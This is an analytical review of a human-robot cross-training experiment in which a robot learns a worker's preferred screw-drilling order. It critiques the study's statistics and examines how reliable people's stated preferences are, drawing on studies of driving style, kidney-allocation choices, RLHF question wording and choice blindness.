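Comparing the two policies is worthwhile only if agreement is related to how well the partners work together. The best evidence for this comes from human teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus reviewed 23 studies of 1,511 teams, including the tank platoons in the study from which Nikolaidis and Shah took their method. Nineteen correlations between the similarity of members' mental models and team performance, from 1,363 teams, averaged 0.33 after correction for unreliable measurement. Teams with more similar mental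 models tended to do better, but the similarity accounted for only about 11% of the variation in performance.

The link with how well members coordinated, planned, backed each other up and otherwise worked together was weaker and more variable. The 17 correlations averaged 0.22, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus expected most true values to lie between −0.06 and 0.50.

The robot score is a plain percentage of matches, so the closest comparison is with studies that used simple agreement indices such as percentage overlap. In these studies, similarity had a correlation of 0.39 with performance and −0.06 with teamwork, which is odd if shared mental models help teams by making cooperation smoother. However, the first figure is based on only three correlations and the second on five, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against drawing conclusions from such fine comparisons. In studies that used concept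 mapping or card sorting, a category that includes written action sequences, the correlations were 0.31 for performance and 0.17 for teamwork. These figures are somewhat more encouraging because written sequences are closer to what the robot questionnaire collects.

The correlation in human teams is weak evidence that similarity would help a person work with a robot. Good teams may grow alike as a result of working well, so the correlation doesn't show that making two partners more alike will improve their work. Similarity in a human team also compares what two people know, while in the screw task it compares what one person wants with what a machine will do. The second kind may plausibly matter more, since a robot that acts against the worker's wishes gets in her way directly, but this has to be tested with robots.

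Similarity between two partners' mental models also differs from accuracy, which is agreement with the facts or, in practice, with an expert. A worker and a robot can agree on a bad procedure, such as drilling at full speed while the worker's hand is next to the bit. Nikolaidis and Shah cite earlier research in which human teams with similar models outperformed teams whose models were more accurate but less similar. They use this finding to argue that a robot should adapt to its partner even if it has already learned a sound way of working from experts. The meta-analysis can't show whether the finding holds in general, because DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus left out studies that only compared team members with an expert.

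In the screw task, every order in which each screw goes in before the drill comes down produces the same finished part. None of these orders is more correct than another, so the participant's preference is a reasonable standard. If the order affected the strength of the joint, a similarity of 1 could mean that the robot had learned her mistake. The researcher would then need to add a third column to the table for the action an engineer would choose, and score both the participant and the robot against it.

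## What happened when people and a robot trained by swapping roles?

In cross-training, teammates swap roles to learn each other's part. Psychologists also use the term when people only hear about a teammate's job or watch someone do it. Marks, Sabella and colleagues (2002), in *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness*, ran two experiments with computer simulations, one with 45 teams and one with 49. In both, cross-training helped members develop a shared model of how the team worked together. Teams whose members had more similar models performed better, apparently because they coordinated better. The experiments were less consistent about how thorough the training must be, so they don't settle whether people need to do a teammate's job or only learn about it.

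Nikolaidis and Shah chose the full swap, which earlier research had linked most strongly to better team performance. It also suits a team that includes a robot, because the robot can record what a person does when she takes over the drill and learn from it. The robot would learn nothing if she only listened to a talk about drilling.

### How a robot learns from the swap

Each round of training has two phases. Nikolaidis and Shah ran the rounds in a simulator because practising with a real industrial robot on an assembly line or in space can cost too much.

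In the *forward phase*, the participant places the screws and Abbie drills them according to its current policy. Abbie records each state, its own action and the state that followed, and uses this record to update the transition probabilities, which are its estimate of what the participant will do. In the *rotation phase*, the participant drills and Abbie places the screws. Whenever she takes a drilling action a in state s, the algorithm adds a fixed amount r to the robot's reward for that action:

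R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + r

The computer then recalculates the policy, and the next round begins.

The constant r has to be large compared with the starting rewards, or the demonstrations will change the policy too slowly. Suppose screw A is loose, the other holes are empty, and Abbie starts with a reward of 5 for waiting and 0 for drilling. If r is 10, one demonstration of drilling puts it ahead, 10 to 5, but if r is 2, it takes three demonstrations to put drilling ahead, 6 to 5. (This ignores the rewards from later steps, which the real calculation includes.) The experiment had three training rounds, so with the smaller r, Abbie would have waited through every forward phase, and the participant would never have practised with a robot that did what she wanted.

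The two phases also depend on each other. When Abbie places screws in the rotation phase, it picks each placement at random, using the probabilities it has estimated for the participant. She therefore sees her own habits only as well as Abbie has learned them, which isn't very well early on. If the designer starts the estimate with one imaginary observation of each hole, and she begins with A in the first forward phase, Abbie then gives A a probability of only 2/4. Half the time, it will begin with a different hole, and she will demonstrate how to drill in a state she would never have created herself.

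The forward phase also depends on her demonstrations. Once she has demonstrated prompt drilling, the next forward phase can reach the states that follow from it, and Abbie's estimate of her behaviour improves in the states that matter to her.

### The group that rated the robot instead

Nikolaidis and Shah randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group cross-trained. The other always placed the screws and rated each of Abbie's actions as good, neutral or bad, which gave the robot a reward of +r, 0 or −r, with the same r as in cross-training.

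The robot in the rating group learned with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that stores a value for every action in every state. After each rating, the algorithm moves the action's value part of the way towards the rating plus the discounted value of the next action. λ sets how strongly a rating also affects the actions that came shortly before. Sarsa(λ) was a reasonable baseline because other roboticists used it widely and the researchers tuned its settings to work as well as possible on the screw task.

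Ratings still carry less information than demonstrations. If screws A and B are loose and the robot, Abbie, waits, a rating of "bad" shows that waiting was wrong but not which screw to drill. A participant who drills A herself shows both.

The equal r is also less fair than it looks. The researchers set the learning rate at 0.3, which means that each rating closes only 30% of the gap between the old value and the new evidence. Take the earlier example with r at 10, where waiting starts at 5 and drilling at 0, and again ignore later steps. After one "bad", the value of waiting is

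5 + 0.3 × (−10 − 5) = 0.5,

which is still higher than the value of drilling. It takes a second "bad" to bring it down to −2.65. Since the robot always chooses the action with the highest value, it waits in the first two rounds and drills A for the first time in the third. Only then does it reach the state in which A is drilled and B is loose. If it starts out inclined to wait there too, the training ends before the participant can correct it.

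A cross-trained robot would need only one demonstration in each of those states. The numbers in this example are invented, but they match the case of the participant whose robot learned to drill only the first screw promptly.

### How well the robot matched people's answers

After three rounds, the 36 participants stated their preferred actions with the elicitation tool and then did the job with the real Abbie, which followed the policy it had learned in the simulator. Each participant wore a glove tracked by motion capture so the robot could recognise their actions.

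Mental model similarity averaged 0.96 in the cross-trained group and 0.75 in the rating group (p < 0.01, meaning that a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the training made no difference). Nikolaidis and Shah don't give the group sizes, but nearly all the average ratings they report fit 19 people in the cross-trained group and 17 in the rating group. If those sizes are right and three drilling actions were scored per person, the robot's policy differed from participants' preferred actions on 2 of 57 drilling actions in the cross-trained group and 13 of 51 in the rating group. At least 17 of the 19 cross-trained participants would then have matched the robot's policy on all three actions.

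That is a big difference, but the paper gives no scores from before the training, so it doesn't show how much either group improved. Some participants who wanted Abbie to wait may have started with a high score, because the ratio doesn't count early drilling. Random assignment should spread these participants across both groups, but with fewer than 20 people in each, the split could easily be uneven.

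The robot's uncertainty about the participant, measured by the entropy rate, also fell further with cross-training. The difference between the two groups was significant after the third round (p = 0.04). This comparison covers the 28 people who kept the same preference throughout.

The participants themselves noticed a difference. They rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 5, and the groups differed on all of these (p < 0.01):

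| Statement, in short | Cross-trained group | Rating group |
|---|---|---|
| Abbie followed my preference in the last training round | 4.52 | 2.71 |
| The real Abbie followed my preference | 4.74 | 3.12 |
| I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Abbie is trustworthy | 4.05 | 3.00 |
| Abbie perceives my preferences accurately | 4.16 | 2.76 |
| Abbie doesn't understand how I'm trying to do the task | 1.89 | 3.24 |

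The gap is wider on whether Abbie followed their preferences than on whether they trusted it, which makes sense because a robot can be reliable without working the way a person prefers. The groups did not differ significantly on feeling comfortable close to Abbie or on working with it towards goals they had both agreed on. The second result is a little surprising if cross-training creates a shared mental model, but everyone had the same obvious goal of getting three screws drilled, and the statement may have been too general to pick up a disagreement about timing.

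### How smoothly they worked with the real robot

The researchers also measured how smoothly each pair worked together. An analyst who knew neither the experiment's purpose nor the participants' groups timed their movements from video. These measures depend heavily on how a person likes to work, since someone who wants all the screws placed first will rarely move at the same time as the drill. The comparison therefore covers only the 20 people who said they liked to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the previous one.

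In the cross-trained group, the person and the robot moved at the same time for an average of 5.44 seconds, 71% longer than the 3.18 seconds in the rating group. The cross-trained participants waited 7.19 seconds for the robot, 29% less than the 10.17 seconds in the rating group. Nikolaidis and Shah report this as 41% less idle time, and MIT News repeated the figure in its article about the experiment, but 41% is how much longer the rating group waited than the cross-trained group. The robot's idle time was half as long after cross-training, at 4.61 seconds instead of 9.22.

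Some people in the rating group also stood back while the robot was moving, so their hands were farther from it on average. Cross-training may reduce fear or tension, as Nikolaidis and Shah suggest, but the two groups reported similar levels of comfort near the robot. People who aren't afraid may also stand back because they don't know what the drill will do next.

The p-values for these four measures range from 0.02 to 0.04. None would pass a strict correction for testing four things at once, which would require a value below 0.0125. That correction is probably too strict here, because the measures are closely related. If Abbie starts drilling earlier, its idle time falls and the time in which both partners move usually rises. But because the measures are related, the four results also aren't four separate confirmations.

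Nikolaidis and Shah suggest that greater trust may partly explain the extra simultaneous movement, since people who trust a robot may be more willing to work while it moves. What Abbie learned may also explain it. All 20 people wanted Abbie to drill while they placed the next screw. If Abbie hadn't learned to do this, the two of them could hardly move at the same time, however much the person trusted it. The researchers noticed that some people waited because the robot hadn't learned their preference and others because they weren't sure what it would do. Comparing only the pairs in which the learned policy matched the person's answers perfectly would help to separate these explanations. If the cross-trained pairs still worked more smoothly, the person's trust or understanding must have contributed.

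### Was the match built into the method?

If a cross-trained participant enters the drilling actions she has just demonstrated into the elicitation tool, and r is large enough, the robot's policy will match her answers almost automatically. A score of 0.96 shows that the algorithm stored her demonstrations and that she still preferred the same actions afterwards, but it is weaker evidence that she and the robot came to understand each other.

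If you want a robot to do a small job your way, showing it what to do seems to work better than telling it "good" or "bad", and a manufacturer could use that finding whatever it means for theories of teamwork. Testing whether role swapping itself helps, rather than demonstrating, would need a different comparison, because the two groups differed in whether people demonstrated or rated, which learning algorithm the robot used, and whether people experienced the other role. Cross-training also took slightly longer, though the researchers couldn't say by how much because participants kept interrupting the training to talk to them.

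A simple way to separate these would be to add a group that fills in the elicitation tool before training and then works with a robot that follows the answers exactly. The similarity between each person's answers and the robot's policy would be 1 from the start, without role swapping. If the cross-trained pairs still worked together more smoothly than these pairs, the likely reason would be experience of the other role. If they didn't, the elicitation tool could replace the training, at least for a task this small.

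The entropy result has a similar weakness. Sarsa(λ) doesn't use transition probabilities, so the result can't explain anything Abbie did with the rating group. The entropy result also isn't independent of the similarity score. If a robot never learns to drill promptly for someone who wants it to, that failure lowers the similarity score and keeps the entropy rate high.

Leaving out the eight people who changed their preference may also have favored the cross-trained group. In a follow-up analysis of the same trials, Nikolaidis and colleagues describe five people who changed the order in which they placed the screws, four of whom had cross-trained. Cross-trained people who changed their preference ended the training with a significantly different entropy rate from those who kept it. The exclusion was sensible because Nikolaidis and Shah wanted to know whether the robot becomes more certain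 about a consistent person. But the result for all 36 people is needed to know what to expect from a new worker.

### Did the people move towards the robot?

Some of the match may come from people adopting the robot's way of working during the training. Shah told MIT News that swapping roles helps a person learn what the robot is likely to do, and that "it is adaptation on the person's side that results in a better team performance".

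This is an attractive explanation for the smoother teamwork, but the experiment didn't test it. Nobody asked the participants to predict Abbie's next action, which would have shown whether the cross-trained group understood the robot better. As long as people answered with what they wanted, a change in their preferences would raise the similarity score, but better prediction alone wouldn't.

A later experiment makes it easier to see how often people change what they want. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) asked people online to help a simulated robot called HERB carry a table through a door. Either HERB or the person could end up facing the door. HERB's policy favoured having HERB face it, because its sensor could then see the way, and the researchers kept only participants who had initially chosen the opposite. At each step, the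 participant clicked to turn the table one way or the other, and the table moved only if HERB had chosen the same direction.

Some of the 69 participants cross-trained with the robot HERB in one forward phase and one rotation phase, and 26% of them used HERB's strategy in the final run. Another group worked with a version of HERB that tried to lead willing people towards its own strategy, and 57% of them switched to it. The percentages and the reported test result are consistent with groups of 23, with 6 people switching after cross-training and 13 in the other group.

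Most cross-trained people therefore kept their preference, but about a quarter gave it up after a short exposure to a robot that acted against it. No group repeated the task without opposition from HERB, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway. People also had more reason to switch than in the screw task, because when the table didn't move, the obvious response was to try the other direction. Abbie's waiting was only a nuisance, since participants could keep placing screws.

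In the 2013 experiment, 28 of the 36 participants kept their preference, so people changing their preference to match the robot's policy can't explain most of the high scores. Smaller shifts are harder to rule out. A participant might still say she prefers "placing the next screw while Abbie drills" but have come to accept that Abbie starts a step late.

In 2013, Nikolaidis and Shah presented cross-training as a process of mutual adaptation, in contrast to methods in which a skill passes only from the person to the robot. By 2017, Nikolaidis and colleagues were listing it among the methods in which only the robot adapts. Both descriptions can be right, because the algorithm does not predict or encourage changes in the person, but people sometimes change anyway.

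### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

The closest thing to a repeat of the main experiment is an earlier study from 2012, in which Nikolaidis and Shah compared cross-training with learning from ratings entirely in a virtual environment. Cross-training made the robot's model converge more (p = 0.02), and participants agreed more that the robot had followed their preferences (p = 0.01). This adds some support to the main result, but the same two researchers ran both studies with the same kind of comparison, so any flaw in that comparison would affect both.

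The 2015 journal version by Nikolaidis and colleagues again compares cross-training with standard reinforcement learning. It also discusses how a robot could use changes in the entropy rate to detect human errors during the task, which the 2013 paper only listed as future work. The 2017 review *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* summarizes the 2013 result without testing it.

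No other laboratory appears to have published a replication, which matters more because the study was small. The main results come from a few dozen people at one university, each working with one robot on a task with three screws, and some results come from only 20 or 28 of those people. Even a small replication with factory workers would add a lot to the evidence.

Repeating the study with a bigger task would be harder to organise, because each rotation phase shows the robot what the person wants along only one path through the task. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, acknowledge that more complex tasks would need many training rounds, which people may find tedious.

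Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) looked at training the person instead. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, they gave people a visual tool for reviewing their own simulated search mission with robots. The tool didn't lead to significantly better team performance than the other conditions. Watching a replay is quite different from taking over the robot's job, so this result doesn't contradict Shah's explanation. But it suggests that helping people understand a robot won't necessarily make the team work better, and that her explanation needs its own test.

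## How reliable are the preferences people state?

Counting matches between the elicited and learned policies treats the person's answers as the standard the robot has to meet. Those answers can fail in three ways. The person may change their mind, they may slip and act against a preference they still hold, or their answer may depend on how the researcher asked the question, so a different questionnaire would have produced a different elicited policy. The robot should follow a real change of mind and usually ignore a slip, but only the researcher can fix a bad question.

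### Six trials that did not go to plan

After the main experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues re-examined six of the 36 trials, which they had chosen because the participant switched strategy or the work was inconsistent in some other way.

| Subject | Training | Preferred placing order | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swapped roles | B, A, C | Placed A, C, B in the third round, then B, A, C again with the real robot |
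| 2 | Swapped roles | A, C, B | Switched to C, A, B in the third round, on purpose |
| 3 | Swapped roles | A, C, B | Placed B, A, C in the third round and A, B, C with the real robot |
| 4 | Rated the robot | B, C, A | Never switched, but the robot failed to learn the preference |
| 5 | Rated the robot | C, B, A | Switched to A, B, C in the second round |
| 6 | Swapped roles | C, B, A | Placed A, B, C with the real robot without noticing |

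Subject 6 is the clearest case of someone not acting as she said she would. She trained consistently and the robot learned her order, but she then did something else without realizing it, so she can't have changed her mind. Her slip also created a situation that her answers didn't cover. She had said what she wanted once C was in, but the bench now had only a loose screw in A, a configuration that doesn't occur on her preferred path.

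Subject 2 used his third round to test the robot, saying that he "wanted to see the response of the system to bimodal preferences". His original statement may still have been true, and a robot that treated the third round as his real preference would have learned something false about him. Subject 3 used three different orders in four runs, which suggests someone who didn't much care about the order and named one because the researchers asked. Subject 5 may really have changed his mind. Subject 4 is on the list only because the robot did badly, which can look the same as a person being unreliable.

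It is hard to say how common these changes were. Nikolaidis and Shah count 28 people who did not change their preference and therefore eight who did. The later analysis has six trials, but only five people in it switched their placing order, and one of them (Subject 6) switched after the training was over. That leaves four people who visibly changed their order during training, compared with eight whose preference supposedly changed. The two counts may measure different things, since someone could keep placing A, B, C throughout and still decide, after trying it, that she would rather have the drilling done at the end. Neither paper explains the difference, so the share of participants who changed could be about one in nine or more than one in five.

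### What the entropy rate picked up

Nikolaidis and colleagues wanted to know whether the entropy rate, the robot's average uncertainty about the person's next move, could reveal such changes as they happen. It worked well for Subject 6, falling during training and then rising sharply when she worked with the real robot.

The earlier calculation for the empty bench shows why. After she started with hole C in three rounds, the counts were 4, 1 and 1 and the entropy was 1.25 bits. Starting with C again would lower the entropy to 1.15 bits, while starting with A would raise it to 1.38 bits.

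Subject 1's entropy rate also rose when the order changed in the third round, and fell again when the old order came back. But Subject 5's barely changed when he switched in the second round. Nikolaidis and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that he switched early, when the robot's uncertainty about him was still high. In the same example, one round of starting with C leaves an entropy of 1.50 bits, and starting with A in the next round changes it to 1.52, a difference too small to notice on a graph. The second, given earlier, is that the robot never learned to drill promptly, so it gathered no evidence about most of his preferred path.

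Subject 3 changed order twice, but the entropy rate ended slightly lower than after the first round. It also fell for Subject 4, who never changed order, but more slowly than for a seventh participant whom the researchers added as an example of successful training. The entropy rate can therefore fall slowly either because the person changes order or because the robot isn't learning.

Nikolaidis and colleagues could link every rise they saw to something the person had done. That is encouraging, but a reliable measure must also change when people switch and stay steady when they don't. It changed little for two of the five people who switched, and the paper shows only one consistent, successful trial for comparison. The researchers also knew who had switched before they looked at the curves, which makes it easy to find an explanation for each change. They acknowledge that six cases can't establish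 statistical significance. In the main experiment, among people who had swapped roles, those who switched ended training with a different entropy rate from those who didn't, but a difference between group averages doesn't show that the measure can detect when one person changes her mind.

To get a quick warning, a robot could use the surprise of each single move instead. In the example above, starting with A is more than four times as surprising as starting with C, and the robot can calculate this as soon as the screw goes in. The entropy changed by only about a tenth. The robot also can't compute the entropy during training, because the published calculation uses the policy that the person states afterward.

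Nikolaidis and colleagues propose that the robot slow down or keep a wider distance from the person when uncertainty jumps. This is sensible whatever the cause. Whether she is absent-minded, testing the robot or has found a better way to work, her hands are not where the robot expected them, so it should give her more room. To change its learned policy, however, the robot would need to know why she acted unexpectedly.

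### Do people want a machine to act as they do?

Some people are consistent in their answers but still wrong about themselves. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested the common assumption that aggressive drivers want aggressive cars and cautious drivers want cautious ones. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. They later returned as passengers and rode through some of the same traffic situations in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. Nobody told them that one of the styles was their own.

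In a pilot, people recognised their own driving by its mistakes, such as braking too early because the simulator's brake was stiff. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted the controls, smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble, changed the scenery and the surrounding cars, and showed the situations in a different order. They kept the distances to other cars the same because those were part of the style they wanted people to judge. They also gave each drive a defensiveness score based on measurements such as the gap to the car in front and the speed through a turn.

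The passengers preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (t = −2.58, p = 0.012). The style they thought was their own correlated strongly with the style they preferred (0.86), and on each task the two were the same for 80% to 93% of them. But the style they thought was their own had a correlation of only 0.40 with how they had actually driven, and on each task 46% to 67% of them failed to identify their own driving.

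These results are less clear-cut than the usual summary, which is that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. Six of the 15 participants never preferred a different style to their own. The preference for caution was significant in only two of the four tasks, and in one task people chose a style slightly more aggressive than their own. One of them complained about a replay of their own lane change that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". The test also treats about 60 choices as independent although they came from 15 people, so the true p-value is probably higher. Participants recognised their own style between a third and just over half of the time, whereas guessing among the four styles would be right about a quarter of the time.

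The correlation of 0.86 could also be explained in two ways. People may have a picture of themselves as drivers and want a car to match it, or they may find a ride they like and, because it seems sensible, assume they drive that way. In the second case, "like me" means little more than "good", and a designer would learn almost nothing by asking people whether they want the robot to do the job their way.

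The study is as much a problem for robots that learn by demonstration as for those that learn by asking. A car that copied these people would have driven less cautiously than they liked on average, because it would have copied how they drive when they are holding the wheel and know when they are about to brake. In cross-training, the robot also learns what it should do from what the person does when she has the drill, so the demonstrations can't show whether she would like a machine to be more careful than she is.

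Basu and colleagues know that people wanted more caution than they demonstrated because the passengers said so after each ride. The study therefore doesn't show that actions are more reliable than statements. It gives most weight to people's judgements about something they have just experienced, and much less to their general descriptions of themselves. The elicitation tool for the screw task falls somewhere between these two kinds of statement, because the person has practised only some of the configurations it shows.

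A newer study with better equipment suggests the same. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024), 32 people sat in a car cabin on a moving platform and travelled a simulated country road. They first steered by hand, which they were told was to get to know the road, while the researchers secretly recorded their steering. Later the car drove them in four ways, one of which replayed that recording. They rated their satisfaction at 8.34 out of 10 with a passive style and 6.96 with the replay, and their trust in the system at 3.95 out of 5 and 3.55 respectively. The computer controlled the speed throughout, so the comparison is only about steering. Some of the difference may not be due to style, because the replay also included any clumsy corrections people made in an unfamiliar simulator.

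In the Florida Atlantic University study *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021), Jamie Craig and Mehrdad Nojoumian asked 352 people 46 questions about how they drive and how a self-driving car should drive. Most wanted a car that drove less aggressively than they did, but people who trusted artificial intelligence and self-driving cars at least somewhat wanted one that drove as they did.

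This partly contradicts Basu and colleagues, although it appears to support them. Their passengers wanted the car to drive the way they believed they drove themselves, while most people in the survey wanted it to drive more gently than that. Trust may explain the difference, if students who volunteer to be driven by a computer resemble the trusting group in the survey. Another possible explanation is that riding in a car differs from imagining the ride. The university's account also uses "expect" and "prefer" interchangeably, but someone who expects a self-driving car to be timid may not want it to be.

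### Asking the same question again

Most studies ask each question once, so they can't tell a settled preference from a passing one. Some of the best data on repeated questions come from a much weightier choice than where to drill. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the choices came up repeatedly. The researchers swapped the patients from left to right and shuffled the lines of their descriptions to make repeats harder to recognise.

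In the larger of the two studies, which covers 52 people, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in the easy cases, where one patient was better placed in most respects. In the three controversial cases, they gave a different answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six cases.

People don't seem to change their answers out of carelessness. They had to confirm each choice or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time. On the controversial cases, they also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, for example 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1. The best predictor of a change was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues used all of a person's answers to estimate how much weight she gave to things like years of life gained, and then calculated how far apart the two patients were by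 those weights. The smaller the gap, the more her answers varied.

If workers waver mostly between options they value almost equally, it will matter little to them when a robot picks the "wrong" one. In kidney allocation, by contrast, a choice can be close and still matter enormously to the two patients. Repeating a question can also help show whether a worker has a preference, since one who answers A today and C tomorrow probably doesn't mind which screw Abbie drills first.

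In a follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) examined whether such changes are noise or real changes of mind, using data from 404 people who had made similar kidney choices in three to five sessions. On average, their answers to a repeated case changed between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. About half of the participants gradually simplified their decisions, relying more on whatever mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they thought, which would make their later answers better, or they may have grown tired and started to take short cuts, which would make their earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle which it was, even with several sessions per person, because they don't contain the reasons.

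The same problem would arise if a participant said before the training that Abbie should drill promptly, and said afterwards that Abbie should wait. A researcher would know from the two answers that something had changed, but would still have to ask the participant why.

Fitting a model to people's answers can also make them look less consistent than they are. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each session and found that the models from two of a person's sessions would make the same choice 82.7% of the time on average. But when they applied the same procedure to answers from an imaginary person who always followed one fixed rule, the models still agreed only 89.3% of the time. More than half of the apparent inconsistency could therefore have come from fitting a model to 60 answers. A robot that learns a policy from three training rounds has far less data, so its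 policy may change from one week to the next even if the person has not.

### When the wording does the work

Even a person with stable wishes can state different preferences depending on the question. To show this convincingly, a researcher has to know what the person wants, and in most studies nobody knows. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by giving people a goal. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour.) Their participants learned a simple delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then said which path they preferred in pairs of short paths.

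There are at least two reasonable ways to answer. Suppose the destination is six moves away. On one path, the vehicle makes three moves and picks up two coins, for a net loss of one point, and ends up seven moves from the destination. On the other, it makes three moves straight towards the destination and loses three points. If the vehicle then drives directly to the destination and finds no more coins, it finishes with 42 points on the first path and 44 on the second. Someone who judges by the points so far will choose the first path, and someone who judges by the quality of the decisions will choose the second, even though both want the same thing.

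Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could push people towards either way of judging paths by displaying the relevant number next to each path, even without telling them to use it. Each of the three groups in that experiment had about 40 people, and the effect was statistically significant for both kinds of number (p < 0.01). Training people to calculate the number also worked, at least when they then judged paths in the same game.

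Changing only the question had a smaller effect. One group saw "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?". The second wording moved people significantly towards counting the points so far (p < 0.05). The third had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge decisions without prompting. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did shift answers significantly, but towards a way of judging that the researchers had not intended. Each of these groups had only nine or ten people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The result is still a useful warning that a short question can have an unintended effect, even when an experienced team writes it.

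The researchers present this finding as a tool. An interface can encourage people to judge in the way an algorithm assumes they do, and the algorithm will then learn their goals more accurately. For a study meant to check what a robot has learned, the same finding is a problem. The worker in the two-hole task at the start of this report gets 2 points of satisfaction if the robot drills the first screw now and none yet if it waits, but the whole job is worth more to her if it waits. "What should the robot do right now?" prompts her to think about the next few seconds, while "What should the robot do here so that the job goes the way you like?" prompts her to think about the whole job. A researcher could therefore get two different policies from the same worker, and the robot would match one better than the other.

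### Can people know what they want?

Some psychologists doubt self-reports more generally. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no access to the causes of their own judgements and make up plausible ones without realising it. In their best-known example, shoppers compared several identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to prefer the one on the far right. Nobody mentioned the position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

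In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. People didn't notice most of the swaps and explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

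Researchers in a third line of work hold that many preferences don't exist until somebody asks. People facing an unfamiliar choice work out an answer on the spot from whatever is in front of them, so the answer varies with the setting. Keswani and colleagues draw on this idea when they suggest that some participants were still forming their views on kidney allocation during the study.

There are good reasons to think that most of this doesn't apply to the screw task. If all of it did, the elicited policy would be a by-product of the questionnaire. But Nisbett and Wilson questioned people's explanations, and they accepted that people know more than an observer does about their own evaluations and plans. People use the elicitation tool to say what they want Abbie to do, and they can answer correctly while being quite wrong about why they want it. The objection is much stronger when a researcher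 asks for reasons in order to understand a disagreement.

The job is also simple, and the person has just spent three rounds doing it when the tool appears, unlike someone comparing strangers' faces or deciding for the first time who should live. In the main experiment, the answers of people in the group that swapped roles matched the robot's policy on 96% of the drilling actions. A random answer would usually have caused a mismatch, so there can't have been many. The match is weaker evidence of how long the preferences last, since people answered minutes after demonstrating the same actions, and it is no evidence about bigger jobs in which most of the questions would be new to them.

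Choice blindness is harder to dismiss, because Subject 6 did something very like it when she got a different result from the one she had chosen and didn't notice. If she was indifferent to the order, this did no harm. But a robot that had prepared for C, B, A could have been moving towards the hole she was reaching for.

### Behaviour misleads too

Behaviour can be misleading too, so researchers should not ignore what people say. Economists call what a person's behaviour suggests she wants a revealed preference. A robot can infer revealed preferences without asking anyone, but several people in the six trials behaved in ways that would have misled such a robot.

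Subject 5 is the best example. He said he wanted Abbie to drill each screw once it was in place. With the real robot, he placed a screw and waited, but nothing happened, so he gave up and placed all the screws himself. Anyone who had only the record of that run would conclude that he liked to place all the screws before the drilling began, when he did so only because the robot left him no alternative. A robot that learned from the run would treat the result of its own mistake as his preference, and it would become more certain the more patiently he put up with the mistake.

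Subject 2 acted out of curiosity in his third round, and Subject 6 was thinking of something else during her last run. In all three cases, the person's words were a better guide than their behaviour, or at least the only sign that the behaviour needed a second look. In the driving studies, by contrast, people's general descriptions of themselves were a poor guide to how they drove. Neither stated preferences nor behaviour can therefore serve as a fixed standard for testing the other, and a study is safer if it collects both.

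### Checks a study can run

**Repeating the questions.** The simplest check is to show the same configurations twice, some time apart and with a different appearance, for instance with the workbench seen from the other side. The result needs careful reading, because two answers from the same person disagree more often than either of them departs from her usual view. Suppose there are two options, drilling and waiting, and she gives her usual answer with probability q each time, independently. Her two answers then agree with probability

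a = q² + (1 − q)²

If q is 0.86, as in the controversial kidney cases, a is only 0.76. A robot that always did what she usually asks for would match 86% of her answers, which is more than she matches herself. The researcher observes a and can work back to q:

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) ÷ 2

This q is roughly the highest similarity score any robot could be expected to reach. A robot that scores 0.75 could still improve a lot if q is 0.98, but very little if q is 0.78. Three drilling decisions are too few to estimate q for one person, but 36 people would provide 108 pairs of answers, enough for a rough average.

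Some answers would change over time even without training, so a difference between the answers people give before and after training doesn't show that the training caused it. If the researcher asks twice before the training and once after it, the difference between the first two sets of answers shows how much answers vary anyway, and only change beyond that can be due to the training. People whose answers changed can then say whether they discovered a better way to work, gave in to the robot or hadn't realised that they were answering differently.

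**Comparing answers with execution.** The placing actions people say they prefer can be compared directly with what they do in the task, which is how the researchers found Subject 6. Briefly discussing the video of the run with the person would show which differences were slips and which were decisions. The comparison is harder for the drilling actions, which the similarity score is based on, because Abbie does the drilling in the real task and the person can only judge the result. Nikolaidis and Shah already asked everyone how far the real Abbie had followed their preference, so they could check whether the people with a perfect similarity score were also satisfied. Someone whose answers matched the robot's policy completely but who was unhappy with how it drilled probably didn't state what they wanted.

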